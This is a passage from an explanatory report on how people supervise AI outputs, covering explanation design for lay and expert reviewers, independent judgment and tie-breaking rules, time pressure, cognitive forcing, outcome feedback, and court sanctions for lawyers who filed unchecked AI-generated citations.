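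The AI's own performance explains part of the improvement. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases in which every version of the AI was equally right or wrong. They did find one when they analysed all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct.

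Radiologists shown the list of five followed a wrong first suggestion 63% of the time when its explanation was correct, and 80% of the time when the explanation was wrong too, even though the list looks like the most cautious format because it offers alternatives to the first diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete, which discourages people from considering other diagnoses. If it has that effect on radiologists, deployers shouldn't assume, without testing, that a list of alternatives will protect laypeople.

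Dermatologists diagnosed melanoma slightly more accurately when the AI gave explanations modelled on their own way of reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% when they saw only the AI's prediction to 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. With the explanation, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

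Laypeople gained more than experts in a study of false news. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge eight news items with help from a simulated AI. The AI rated each item's truthfulness and showed the rating alone, with highlighted passages and a readability score, or with a short written explanation. The researchers deliberately made two of the eight ratings wrong.

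| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The AI was right 75% of the time, so the crowdworkers did better with it than either did alone. With the written explanations, their accuracy no longer differed significantly from the journalists'. This is a much better result for laypeople than in the skin experiment, perhaps because of what the explanations contained. People wrote them and could include facts from fact-checking websites that weren't in the article, whereas GPT-4V could only describe a photograph that the participant was already looking at. Schmitt and colleagues describe their explanations as an ideal version of what an AI might one day produce.

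Even so, crowdworkers went along with the two wrong ratings considerably more than journalists did. This comparison is tentative, because only 8 to 10 journalists used each version. The researchers chose the two wrongly rated items because they were clearly true or clearly false, which would make the errors easy to spot, so ordinary errors might be harder to catch. Explanations also led crowdworkers to report more understanding and more trust, which shows that these feelings are poor evidence of good supervision.

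### Telling laypeople what a system does badly

If plain explanations make people trust a system too much, a deployer might try to correct this by explaining its weaknesses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested five introductions to a melanoma detection system on a representative sample of 418 people in the UK. One group saw no examples beforehand, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the system's output a great deal.

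Participants then looked at 15 cases, each showing a photograph with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was, and the researchers compared these ratings with the system's actual performance.

The warning about altered photographs was the only introduction that reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual cases matched the system's performance. It mattered much less than which 15 cases a person happened to see. The ratings did not become more accurate with experience, perhaps because participants never learned which predictions were right.

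The study measured opinions, not decisions, so it can't show whether a warning helps people catch errors. The participants also found it hard to separate how much they trusted a prediction from how accurate they thought it was. After reading a general warning, a person may know that the system is sometimes wrong but still has to do the hardest part, which is working out whether it is wrong this time. A deployer should therefore connect each limitation to something the supervisor can see in a case, such as a blurred photograph, and say what to do about it.

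### What the EU Court of Justice counts as intelligible

The law already sets a standard for how clearly automated decisions must be explained to the people they affect. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on such a decision in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found CK's finances too weak. CK wanted to know how the credit agency had reached this result.

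The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

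If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The benefits officer's list of factors would probably fall short of this standard, because it doesn't show how different data would change the score. A sentence such as "with one move instead of two, your score would have been 0.52" would come closer to what the court suggested, if someone had recalculated the score to check it.

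### Why a supervisor needs something else

The main purpose of the right in CK's case is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. Suppose the agency told CK that the score would have been high enough after three years at the same address, instead of the one year on file. If CK has lived there for five years, that explanation is enough for CK to see the mistake, and CK has a strong reason to report it.

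A clerk at the phone company learns much less from the same sentence. The clerk doesn't know how long CK has lived at the current address and can't tell whether someone who moved recently is less likely to pay the bill. The clerk needs to know whether the score is right about CK, but the sentence only describes how the score responds to the data.

The clerk must also look for mistakes that nobody will complain about, such as a wrong score that gets a customer a contract. Someone contesting a decision can spend an evening on one case, whereas a supervisor may have a hundred cases that day and has to pass the correct ones without delay. The clerk therefore needs a way to tell right scores from wrong ones, while one good argument is enough for CK.

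In one respect, the affected person has a stronger right than the supervisor. The court requires the company to explain the principles it actually applied, which amounts to a faithful explanation, while Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act don't expressly require one for supervisors. But the GDPR right chiefly concerns decisions made without human involvement, so many of these cases have no supervisor, and the person who receives the explanation may be the first to check the decision.

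### Three levels of clarity

A "clear" explanation can mean that a reader understands its words, can predict what the system would do, or can tell when the system is wrong. A deployer can test for each separately.

| What the reader can do | How to test it | Example with the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the words | Ask the reader to put the explanation in their own words | "Two moves and a lower income raised the score" |
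| Predict the system | Show a changed case and ask what the output would be | "Without the drop in income, this file would pass" |
| Notice errors | Show right and wrong outputs and see which ones the reader accepts | "One of these moves is a duplicate, so the score is wrong" |

Plain language, which the FDA recommends for describing how medical software works, makes explanations easier to understand, but it doesn't ensure that people notice when the system is wrong. Most people could follow GPT-4V's remark about the two halves of the mole, and many of them still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Asking people whether an explanation was clear tells us even less, because it measures only whether they feel they understood it.

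Being able to predict a system helps people know when to be careful, but it doesn't by itself let them catch errors. Suppose the town replaced its fraud model with a rule that flags anyone who has moved twice and whose income has fallen. The officer could then predict every flag and still not know which applicants were hiding income.

People can also catch errors without being able to predict what the system will do, as they did when shown paths drawn through mazes. A deployer can therefore leave out much of the technical explanation for lay supervisors if it gives them something they can check.

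An explanation can become easier to read without helping anyone catch errors. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) replaced heat maps with simple drawings of the features behind a prediction. They report that people interpreted the drawings faster and that the drawings better supported laypeople's skin diagnoses. The program adjusts the lines until the drawing matches both the photograph and the classifier's predicted label. If the classifier wrongly predicts melanoma, the program still makes the drawing look more like a melanoma, which could hide the error from a layperson. Zhang and colleagues describe the drawings as rationalisations and don't present them as showing how the classifier works.

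How clear an explanation needs to be depends on the reader's task. A patient who wants to know why the clinic has called may only need to understand the words. Someone planning how many staff will handle the system's flags needs to predict what the system will do. A supervisor who is supposed to stop wrong outputs has to be able to notice them, and rewording the explanation won't make that possible if it contains nothing the supervisor can check.

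### Rewriting an explanation for a receptionist

Imagine a clinic that lets patients send in photographs of moles. A receptionist with no medical training decides whether each patient gets an urgent or a routine appointment, using a system like the one in Ventura and colleagues' study. One of the cases in that study had a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of only 11, and the heat map overlapped with the experts' outline by 90%. The clinic's screen might put it this way:

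> Melanoma score 98/100. Reliability (deep k-nearest neighbours) 11/100. Integrated gradients: 90% overlap with lesion mask.

Few receptionists would understand this, and those who tried might conclude that two high numbers outweigh one low number. A version for the receptionist could read:

> The system gave this photo 98 out of 100 for melanoma, a serious skin cancer. This score is not a 98% chance of cancer, and it could easily be wrong because the photo is very different from the ones used to train the system. The system had only this photo, with no information about the patient's age or medical history, or about whether the mole has grown, changed or bled. It can only tell melanomas from ordinary moles, so a low score does not rule out other skin cancers. You will need a new photo if this one is blurred, badly lit or does not show the mole that the patient is worried about. You will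 also need to ask the patient whether the mole has changed or bled. The patient needs an urgent appointment if the score is above 50, if the reliability is below 30, or if the mole has changed or bled. You cannot tell from the photo whether the score is right, and you do not have to, because the doctor will decide.

The limits of 50 and 30 are invented, and a doctor would have to set the real ones. The first part of the new text presents the reliability score as a reason for doubt. The second identifies missing information, some of which the patient can supply over the phone. This is more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes, because it gives the receptionist a question to ask.

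The heat map has gone. A 90% overlap between the map and the mole shows that the mole influenced the score, but not that the score is right, and it might make the result look more trustworthy than it is. The map would be useful if it highlighted a ruler or a patch of hair instead of the mole. The software could detect this and show a warning only then, so the receptionist doesn't have to interpret a coloured picture for every patient.

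The receptionist could also ask for a second photograph, since small changes in blur or brightness can alter the score. If the new score is 40 instead of 98, even a receptionist who knows nothing about skin can tell that at least one of the two is wrong. Two similar scores wouldn't prove that the system is right, because the same feature of the mole could cause the same error both times.

With this text, the receptionist can understand the result and catch some errors, such as a blurred photograph or a picture of the wrong mole. The receptionist, whose job is to make sure a doctor sees the patient in time, will still miss a wrong score for a good photograph. The riskiest error is a low score for a melanoma that hasn't visibly changed, because the rule would then give the patient a routine appointment. No wording on the screen can solve this, so the clinic needs to make sure routine appointments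 aren't months away.

Plain explanations can increase overreliance, so the clinic should test the new text before using it, on cases that include some planted errors. It could give some receptionists the full text and others only the score and the booking rule, then compare how many wrong scores and how many right ones each group questions. If the receptionists with the full text miss more wrong scores, the clinic should shorten the text to the checks and the rule.

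## Doing an independent analysis when there is no usable explanation

Some systems, such as Rotterdam's model for selecting benefit recipients, give no reasons for individual outputs, and others give reasons that nobody on the staff can check. A supervisor can then find errors only by analysing the case independently, which means reaching a judgment without the system's output or explanation and then comparing that judgment with the output. This takes about as long as doing the job without the system, so under the cost-of-checking rule a deployer should keep it for cases where errors are common or serious.

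### Judging first, then comparing

Suppose the benefits officer's screen showed only the word "investigate", with no score and no factors. The officer could proceed as follows:

1. Judge the case before seeing the output. The officer reads the application and writes down a decision, the main reason for it and any doubts. The software hides the label until then.
2. Use information that the system did not supply. The officer might call the applicant or ask for a bank statement. An officer who reads only the register extract that the system used will fall for the same duplicate entry.
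3. Compare the two results.
4. Settle any disagreement by a rule fixed in advance. For example, a second officer decides, or the town obtains a specified piece of evidence.

In the skin experiments by Xu and colleagues, forming a judgement before seeing the AI's output made little difference to accuracy. However, an officer who hasn't recorded their own judgement has nothing to compare with the output.

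The rule for settling disagreements between the officer and the system has to exist beforehand. Without it, an officer with forty files to finish can adopt the system's label every time because that is quickest, and an officer who dislikes the system can always reject the label.

Neither habit works well. Suppose the officer is right in 70% of cases and the system in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 62% of cases, and about one in ten of those shared answers is wrong. In the other 38%, the system is right 63% of the time and the officer 37%. When they disagree, it therefore makes sense to look at the case again without assuming that the system has failed.

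### Letting a second person break ties

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied one such rule, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person chooses between the two answers.

The tree was more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which the AI gives advice and one person decides, in all 10 datasets tested. The datasets contained 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points across datasets, and the pooled gain was 4.45 points. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, depending on the dataset.

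Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by pairing judgments that people had made without AI, so nobody in these experiments used the tree, and the "tiebreakers" didn't know they were settling a disagreement. In an office, a tiebreaker who sees both answers might side with the AI or with a senior colleague. To get similar results, a deployer should show the tiebreaker only the case. All the tasks had just two possible answers, so the results may not apply to a diagnosis with 34 candidates.

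If *h* is the share of cases that each person gets right and *a* is the share that the AI gets right, the accuracy of the tree is

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the AI and the tiebreaker are right. The formula assumes that the two people are equally accurate and that the errors of all three are unrelated.

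With people at 70% and the AI at 80%, this gives

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.826

The tree is right in 82.6% of cases, more than either the people or the AI alone. It needs a tiebreaker in 38% of cases, so 1,000 cases take 1,380 human judgments.

If the people are right only 51% of the time, the tree's accuracy falls to 66%, far below the 80% that the AI would have managed alone. Rearranging the formula shows how good people have to be for the tree to beat the AI:

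(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*)

An AI that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so the people need odds better than 2 to 1, which means being right in more than two thirds of cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they must be right in more than about 81%.

The tree also usually did better than advice that came with an explanation. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 versions. The tree was clearly more accurate in 11 of these comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three where it was worse all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51.1% of the time on this task, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so relying on the AI worked better than asking a second person.

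The tree's benefit depends heavily on how accurate the tiebreaker is. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. A person from the weakest third did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice if the tiebreaker came from the strongest third, but 1 point worse if the tiebreaker also came from the weakest third. A deployer with few experts should therefore keep them for disagreements and let junior staff make the first judgment.

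### Better on average, worse when the AI is wrong

For supervision, the average matters less than the difference between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

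The tree overturns a wrong answer only if two people in a row get the case right. The table compares different rules over 1,000 cases, again assuming that people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

| What happens after a disagreement | Right decisions | AI errors caught (of 200) | Right AI answers overturned (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer stands | 800 | 0 | 0 |
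| The person's answer stands | 700 | 140 | 240 |
| The person sees the AI's answer and decides | 754 | 112 | 158 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 826 | 98 | 72 |
| An investigation settles it | 921 | 133 | 12 |

The row for advice uses rates that Berger and colleagues measured. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. By sticking to their own answers, they missed many correct ones but also avoided many of the AI's mistakes. The last row assumes an investigation, such as an interview with bank statements at hand, that gets 95% of the disputed cases right.

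In the table, the tree catches 14 fewer errors than advice, a gap of 7 points. The real gap was about 12 points because the errors were related. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with the 70% assumed in the table. A blurred photograph or a well-written fake can mislead two people as well as the AI. The formula therefore overstates how well the tree catches errors, and a deployer should test it on its own past cases before relying on it.

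Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 1,000 cases with the AI right 77% of the time, the tree would lead to about 80 more right decisions than advice would where the AI is right, and about 27 fewer where it is wrong. Advice is better only if each extra AI error that goes uncorrected with the tree does at least about three times as much harm as each mistake the tree prevents, as a missed cancer might.

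In 60 of the 200 errors in the table, the first person makes the same mistake as the AI. No disagreement arises in those cases, so a rule for handling disagreements can catch at most the other 140. Gathering new evidence catches many more of those 140 than getting a second opinion on the same file.

### Radiologists who judged first

According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol have called for a clear separation of roles in radiology, which would keep human and AI judgments apart altogether. In many hospitals, though, the radiologist judges an image first and then has to take the AI's answer into account.

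*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study of radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. The researchers observed over 1,000 diagnoses. The tools gave no reasons for their results, which differed from the radiologist's first judgment more than half the time in every department.

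| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Mammograms, sometimes with ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| AI output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Re-examined each spot and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the spot and dismissed the result | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed the diagnosis |

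The lung radiologists zoomed in on each marked spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One found that the AI had marked three spots he had not. After examining them, he added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third. He never learned why the AI had marked them, but the scan contained enough detail for him to judge them without an explanation.

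The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and had less than three minutes for each on average. They had already seen most of what the AI marked and judged it normal, so they came to see the tool as an extra chore. The bone specialists had more time when they disagreed with their AI tool, but they had nothing new to look at. They also judged age in whole years, so they could not check a result such as 11 years and 8 months. Their tool's developers could have supplied a heat map, but the hospital had not installed one.

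Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists put effort into this kind of checking when the tool reduces their uncertainty, when they have time and when they have other rich evidence to consult. The study covered only three departments, so it can't separate these reasons. It also can't show that the lung department made better diagnoses, because the researchers had no data on long-term patient outcomes. Ignoring the AI may sometimes have been a mistake. For example, a radiologist called a breast patient back because of a spot that the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign after more images.

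In all three departments, supervisors who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's disagreed with it many times, but only one department could resolve the disagreements. Before asking for an independent analysis, a deployer should therefore find out what the supervisor would look at next if the AI disagreed, and how long that would take.

### Call workers who corrected faulty scores

Workers on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a system that scores each report from 1 to 20 but doesn't explain the score. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the system labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

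A software fault then corrupted some of the scores. Database queries returned zeros for families who did have a history with public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to compare the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Workers were less likely to follow a score that was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. After the investigations, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families and for 15% of the others, so the workers had mostly picked the right ones. They also investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

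Workers did less well with scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. This kind of mistake leads to an investigation that the family doesn't need.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had information besides the score. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the system had read a zero. They knew how to read those records because they had learned to make these decisions before the system existed. They therefore had what they needed for an independent analysis, although theirs was not fully independent because they could see the score while deciding.

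An explanation that listed the inputs could have exposed the false zeros, but it could also have led workers to trust the list and stop opening the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possible, and their data can't show which would have happened. They also ask whether workers hired after the system arrived would do as well, since they would never have had to decide without a score.

The evidence is limited because most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, and the "correct" score was itself only a prediction. The researchers studied past records and could not vary one condition at a time, so they can't say how much each source of information contributed. The workers also seem to have corrected case after case without discovering the fault. Finding it was a job for whoever monitored the whole system, because they could have noticed that far too many families had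 a history of zero.

### Lawyers' duty to verify

Unlike the call workers, who could choose whether to look further, a lawyer who files a brief must do so. The Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described this duty in a case over AI-written errors as confirming that every cited case exists, supports the point and is quoted accurately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle Stopping Attorneys from Citing Fake AI-Generated Content* reports that the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held in *United States v. Farris* (2026) that the duty applies whatever tools a lawyer uses.

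Users still need to check the output of specialist products. The lawyer in *Farris* had used one from the legal publisher Westlaw. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering still produced false or unsupported material 17–33% of the time.

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association gives lawyers ethical guidance on generative AI. It expects managers at law firms to set clear policies and says the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. It also suggests that a lawyer who knows a tool well may need to check less. An article in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the same opinion describes the tools as "a rapidly moving target".

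The criticism is persuasive even for a tool that never changes, because a sample without errors doesn't prove that the tool is reliable. If 2% of its citations are false, a brief with 40 unchecked citations has a 55% chance of containing at least one false one. Looking up 40 cases takes an afternoon at most, which is a small burden compared with the penalties courts have imposed on lawyers who didn't check.

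The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer 2,500 dollars in *Fletcher v. Experian* for failing to verify a reply brief that AI had largely or entirely drafted, and for not being forthcoming about it. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), two immigration lawyers had filed briefs with nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations. The court fined each lawyer 2,500 dollars and suspended both from practising before it for six months, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company. Both courts indicated that more candour could have reduced the penalty.

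Courts also hold lawyers responsible for work that they only oversee or sign. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a federal judge fined a California lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who filed invented citations. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which lawyers on both sides filed invented citations and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

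The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Vaquill AI counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Only 116 of them record a professional sanction, since the database also includes warnings.

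These numbers show that a duty to verify isn't enough to make everyone do it. The lawyers had the training, the authority and a quick way to check, and they risked their careers by not checking. The numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI and check its work, or how many false citations go unnoticed. Part of the increase may also come from judges looking harder.

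Looking up the citations also misses some errors. ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Searching a database of judgments won't expose that, so the lawyer has to compare the brief with the trial record. If a brief cites ten real cases, checking them won't reveal an eleventh that overruled one of them. To find it, the lawyer has to research the legal question without relying on the draft, which is an independent analysis.

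### What a layperson can still check

Most of the US entries in the database (885) come from people who represented themselves in court. They could have checked whether a case existed by searching for it, but judging whether it supported their argument would have been much harder.

The same limit applies to lay supervisors, and the formula for the tree shows why a deployer shouldn't ask them for an opinion on the case as a whole. Suppose a layperson who is right 51% of the time makes the first judgment, the AI is right 80% of the time, and an expert who is right 90% of the time breaks ties. The result is

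0.51 × 0.80 + 0.51 × 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.49 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 85.3%

The expert has to look at 49% of the cases. If the deployer sent the expert the same number of cases at random and accepted the AI's answer in the rest, 84.9% of the decisions would be right, so the layperson's judgment adds almost nothing to accuracy.

A layperson can contribute much more by checking facts that require no training in the subject.

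| What to check | How | An error this could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the case | Compare the name, date of birth, file number and date with the original document | The scan belongs to another patient with the same surname |
| Inputs | Compare the values with the original records, and look for duplicates, blanks and unexpected zeros | The system found no earlier reports about a family that has several |
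| Known facts | Ask the person concerned, or use what the staff know first-hand | The system treats an applicant as unemployed, but the file contains this month's payslip |
| Sources | Search for each one on an official website and look for the quoted words | The court has no record of the judgment |

The second check would have exposed the fault in Allegheny County. Laypeople can do this check only if they can open the original records, so a deployer that shows them only an on-screen summary prevents it.

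An output that passes all these checks can still be wrong, so the layperson should record which facts they checked and not sign the output off as verified. Otherwise the next person to handle the case may assume that someone has already assessed all of it.

The deployer should also decide beforehand when the layperson must call an expert. Sensible triggers are:

- a check fails, and correcting the mistake doesn't settle what the right output would be;
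- the layperson can't get the information needed for a check;
- the person concerned disputes the result for a reason that the layperson can't assess;
- a wrong output could do serious or irreversible harm, and only someone with training could recognise it.

The last trigger applies even if every check finds no problem. Under it, the clinic that receives photographs of moles would send a doctor every case that could be a melanoma, including those with a low score. If that is too many cases for the doctor, the receptionist's checks can't substitute for the missing reviews.

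The expert should judge the original material before seeing the system's output. The layperson should pass on anything they found out, such as a patient's remark that a mole has bled, because the expert would otherwise have the same incomplete information as the system.

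## Arranging the review and measuring whether it catches errors

An expert who has the original records can still miss errors if there is no time to read the records, or if the expert never learns which earlier decisions were wrong. The deployer controls both conditions. To test whether changing them helps, the deployer can give supervisors some outputs it knows are wrong and count how many they catch.

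### Time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how a countdown affected 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate and a visual explanation on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

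An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that a common DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

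Experts also moved further towards the AI's figure when they had to hurry. On a scale from 0 (keeping their own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), the average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. At those averages, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI figure of 40% would give a final answer of 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

This gives modest support to the FDA's view that urgency increases automation bias. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to rule out that time pressure affected how often experts switched to a wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases rather than an on-screen clock. No participant repeated the task without AI after two weeks, so some of the 38 switches may have been ordinary inconsistency.

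A deployer can set the caseload by timing the checks it expects. If the benefits officer needs 15 minutes per file to check the register and call the applicant, a seven-and-a-half-hour day is enough for 30 files. An officer given 40 will have to skip some of the checks, even if trained to do them.

### Prompts to think before accepting

Deployers can also design the interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest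 ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that people already inclined to reason things through benefited most. It also quotes a warning that people usually abandon consumer and routine tools that demand mental effort. Supervisors can't abandon a system their employer requires, but they can learn to click through a prompt without reading it.

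Later results are mixed. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but judging first made no clear difference in the skin experiments by Xu and colleagues. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) used a task about reporting illegal online content to compare a conventional explanation with a design that asks people to weigh the evidence. Wrong AI assistance made people much less accurate. The weigh-the-evidence design reduced this effect for some kinds of error, but when the AI interpreted the rules too broadly, people were just as likely to call for removing too much content. When the AI was right, people decided faster with the conventional explanation.

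A prompt therefore adds time to the review of every correct output and may protect against only some errors. Suppose it adds one minute per file and leads officers to catch five more errors in 1,000 files. Each extra error caught then takes over three hours of work, which is still well worth it if an error costs 2,000 euros.

The wording of the prompt probably matters too. An officer can answer "Are you sure?" without looking at anything, but would need to check the register to answer "What dates does the register give for the two moves?" If an entry were duplicated, the officer would see the same date twice.

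### Letting supervisors say they don't know

Some outputs leave a careful supervisor unsure, and AI advice makes people less willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. People with access to its advice almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared unprompted. They answered more questions but were right only about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.

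Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped in part. People then sought and followed the AI's advice less and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI.

The fall in accuracy doesn't apply to an ordinary system, because the advice in these experiments was wrong by design. The reluctance to decline is more relevant to supervision. A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" forces an officer who is unsure to guess, so it should also have a button for referring the file to someone else. Officers won't use that button if their manager treats every referral as a failure.

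### Telling supervisors how their cases turned out

Supervisors seldom learn which of their decisions were right, and neither do participants in most experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI had done worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 10 of the studies gave outcome feedback, usually by showing participants the correct answer after each case.

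The table compares the person and the AI together with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the pair did better. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
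| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations were associated with losses when people got no feedback and with gains when they did. The estimated difference between these two groups was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. The evidence doesn't establish this, though it is plausible, since someone who sees which outputs were wrong can learn what their explanations had in common. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers accounted for other known differences between the studies. However, the estimated gain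 with both explanations and feedback is based on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its interval includes zero.

The analysis also measured overall performance, not the number of errors caught. An officer who learns from feedback that the system is right 95% of the time could become more accurate overall by rejecting its outputs less often, while letting more of its errors through.

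Feedback is still worth trying, but in fraud work it comes late and leaves out the files that officers passed. Officers who hear only about the files they wrongly flagged may learn to avoid that mistake by passing more fraudulent ones. The town could investigate a small random sample of the passed files and tell the officers the results. It can also give officers immediate feedback on test files, because it already knows the answers.

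### Why agreement and overall accuracy mislead

Suppose the town's system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are right. The table compares four officers who review all of them.

| Officer | Agreement with the system | Right decisions | Errors caught (of 50) | Right outputs rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Checks well | 95.1% | 96.1% | 30 | 19 |
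| Rejects 49 files at random | 95.1% | 90.5% | 2 | 47 |
| Checks hard and rejects any doubtful file | 86.0% | 90.0% | 45 | 95 |

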